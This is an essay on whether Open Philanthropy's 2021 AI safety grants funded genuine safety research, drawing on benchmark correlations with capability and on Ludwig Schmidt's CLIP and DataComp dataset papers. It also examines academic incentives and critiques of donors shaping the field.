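*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* summarised the work, and one reader objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than they describe the tests. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. Picking models with strong safeguards could also lower a test's correlation. One author agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist as models grow.

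The date of the models also matters for judging the grants, because Ren and colleagues thought that ANLI and ImageNet-A might once have measured something distinct from general ability. A funder choosing laboratories in 2021 also did not have the 2024 correlations.

The negative correlations for jailbreaks are also less certain than they look. If capability and safety were unrelated, a sample of 26 models would typically show a correlation of about 20%, positive or negative, by chance. Figures between −28% and −43% are therefore decent evidence that capability doesn't increase resistance to jailbreaks, but weak evidence that it reduces it. The pixel result comes from 63 classifiers and is harder to attribute to chance. However, developers had trained all 63 to resist attacks, which can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the negative correlation may partly reflect a trade-off the developers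 chose.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how misleading a small sample can be. They ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models recognised correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. The test's standard score correlated with the same measure at 0.76. That score has another flaw, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

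Other researchers have also found safety properties that don't simply follow capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a chatbot's general rating and its score on a test of whether it is inclined to act dangerously. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine of the tests that had low or negative correlations with capability. Many of these were also nearly uncorrelated with one another, though the three jailbreak tests were closely correlated. Safety, apart from capability, therefore seems to be several qualities rather than one, so a grant for one kind of robustness may do nothing for the others.

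### Ludwig Schmidt's datasets

Open Philanthropy gave Schmidt three years of funding for research on adversarial robustness. At least four papers from that period acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and none of them is mainly about adversarial attacks.

In the earliest study, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated why CLIP was so much more robust to distribution shift than its predecessors. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million images and their captions. On the new ImageNet test that Schmidt had helped build, CLIP models lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy, half the usual drop and a bigger improvement than years of work on new training methods had produced.

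The researchers needed a way to separate robustness from general accuracy, so they used a measure called effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness} = a_2 - \beta(a_1).$$

Here a₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test and a₂ is its accuracy under distribution shift. The function β gives the accuracy under shift expected of a standard ImageNet model with the same a₁. If standard models with 75% accuracy on the ordinary test get 63% under shift, a model that gets 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. The subtraction removes whatever comes from general accuracy alone. Ren and colleagues later asked for safety measures that include this kind of control.

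Fang and colleagues then tested the possible causes. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the same pictures, some with captions and some with ordinary class labels. The captions added no effective robustness. Next, they took about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr and trained a model first on the pictures alone and then on simple labels for about a ninth of them. It was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as a CLIP model trained on the same photographs and their captions (35.7% against 37.9%), and about as robust. Neither the wording of CLIP's prompts nor its training objective explained the difference, and earlier studies had ruled out the number of images. The main cause was the greater variety of CLIP's training pictures.

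Schmidt's group next studied datasets. The best defence of this choice is that robustness researchers have good reason to study datasets if varied data make models robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), which also thanks Open Philanthropy, is about how dataset design affects CLIP's robustness.

Schmidt was also a senior author of *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that released the group's best-known dataset, 5.85 billion links to images with their captions. Other developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The paper acknowledges financial support from two companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, and computing time from a German supercomputing centre. It does not acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so there is no direct evidence that the grant helped pay for the work.

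Open Philanthropy does appear in the next large project, *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a competition in which the training method stays fixed and researchers try to choose better data. The best dataset in the paper's own experiments produced a model with 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's CLIP for the same amount of computing. The model also slightly outperformed a larger one that had needed about nine times as much computing. Careful selection raised ordinary accuracy by 6.9 points and average accuracy under distribution shift by 6.7, compared with using all the available images. Because selection improved capability and robustness almost equally, it is hard to say which of the two a donor had paid for.

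The fourth paper, *DataComp-LM* (2024), is the hardest to defend as safety research. It applies the same approach to language models. Its main result is a model with 7 billion weights that scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best earlier model of that size trained on public data scored 57.1%. The paper mentions safety mainly as a direction for future work.

| Paper | Thanks Open Philanthropy? | Robustness | Capability |
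|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Explained why CLIP copes with new conditions | Little |
| *Quality Not Quantity* | Yes | Studied how the choice of data affects robustness | Little |
| Schuhmann and colleagues | No | Roughly matched OpenAI's models | Public data for large image models |
| Gadre and colleagues | Yes | Better than models trained on ImageNet | Better accuracy for the same computing |
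| *DataComp-LM* | Yes | Not a main subject | A stronger general language model |

Open Philanthropy's share of the two DataComp projects was probably small. Gadre and colleagues thank about ten donors, as well as the National Science Foundation and the organisations that supplied computers. One training run at their largest scale took about 40,000 GPU-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $80,000, a third of what Schmidt's grant provided in a year, so the grant more likely paid for people than for computing.

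Better public data can also help safety research. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that outsiders cannot properly investigate a model's faults when its training data are secret, and other researchers had already searched an earlier LAION collection for offensive material. But companies were gathering large and varied datasets for their own reasons. After Fang and colleagues showed that natural robustness depended on the variety of the training data, commercial progress looked likely to supply it. The finding was a good use of safety money, but it weakened the case for spending more on the same subject. Schmidt's interests kept moving towards more general work. He also co-wrote *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), a report on an open copy of a DeepMind model that reached 80% to 89% of the original's performance.

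### Publishable work

People in the alignment community also point to academic incentives to explain why safety grants end up funding ordinary research. Doctoral students need publications, and reviewers like clear improvements on established tests. A student who spends two years looking for the right question may have nothing to publish, so a small, measurable problem is safer, even if the funder hoped for a new approach to alignment.

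Professors have an incentive to overstate their interest in safety. The Future of Life Institute requires the supervisor of a Buterin fellow to confirm that they will support the student's work on existential safety. A professor who agrees gets a student someone else pays for, and may later press that student to publish like everyone else in the group. Ren and colleagues raised a similar worry about researchers who describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders, but named no grant where this had happened.

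Funders could remedy this by telling students plainly that good reviews are not the purpose of the money. That might let students who plan to leave academia worry less about reviews, but those who want to become professors would still need the papers.

There is still a good case for staying within academic norms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths, along with its drawbacks, when they formed a separate intellectual community. One of those strengths was present in robustness research, where a researcher could build a career by showing that a colleague's defence didn't work, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten methods of detecting attacks. That is valuable in a field where false reassurance is a serious danger. The pressure to publish produced many of the weak defences, but it also gave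 other academics a reason to expose them. A doctorate can also give a student several years of secure funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, more freedom than most jobs.

Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. They thought its verbal arguments were poor at predicting which safety properties would improve as models became more capable. Their criticism is reasonable where good tests exist. But they left out areas without well-established benchmarks, and alignment researchers complain mostly about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

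### Did donors set the agenda?

Critics outside the alignment community worry that safety funders changed universities too much. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how ideas from effective altruism and research on existential risk came together in one community. They described how it develops and spreads its ideas through online community-building (including careers advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Their article appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that mainstream computer science publishing seems constrained by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024).

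Ahmed's broader concern is the stories people tell about AI. According to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, familiar narratives, such as the one about AI as an existential threat, help determine how governments fund research and how journalists and policymakers think about AI. On this view, a donor could influence a university without telling any professor what to study.

The grants to lab heads are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy directly controlled their research. Schmidt received money for adversarial robustness and largely worked on something else. Liang had an open agenda. A well-known professor who disliked the funder's views could usually have turned to public agencies, which had more money for robustness. None of the seven lab heads whose careers can be compared had made alignment their main work, so if Open Philanthropy was trying to impose its view of AI risk on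 them, it had very little success.

A funder can still influence research through grants with open terms by choosing people who already share its concerns. The doctoral fellowships partly did this. Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 call for alignment projects went further, because researchers who thought an AI takeover far-fetched could apply only by arguing from a premise they rejected. A private donor can legitimately set such a condition, but the call fits the critics' description much better than Schmidt's grant does.

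Three of the four mechanisms that Ahmed and colleagues describe also reach people without funding a laboratory. Careers advice, forecasts and prizes can affect which students apply for a doctorate and what they hope to study. A count of lab heads who changed topic would not measure this influence.

The sums were tiny compared with total funding for machine learning, but large compared with other private money for work on catastrophic risks from AI. Such a funder might have little influence over what computer scientists study but a great deal over what people mean by "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with this definition. Under it, research on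 harm from today's systems counts as much as research on future catastrophes. Most work on adversarial attacks also counts without being relabelled, provided the researchers are trying to prevent harm.

Other funders steer academics too, as DARPA did with its awards for young professors. But philanthropists don't answer to an electorate, which is a reason to want fuller explanations than Open Philanthropy gave for its 2021 grants.

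The argument from small sums also weakens as the budget grows. Coefficient Giving plans to spend about 190 times as much on AI in 2026 as the twelve laboratories received in 2021.
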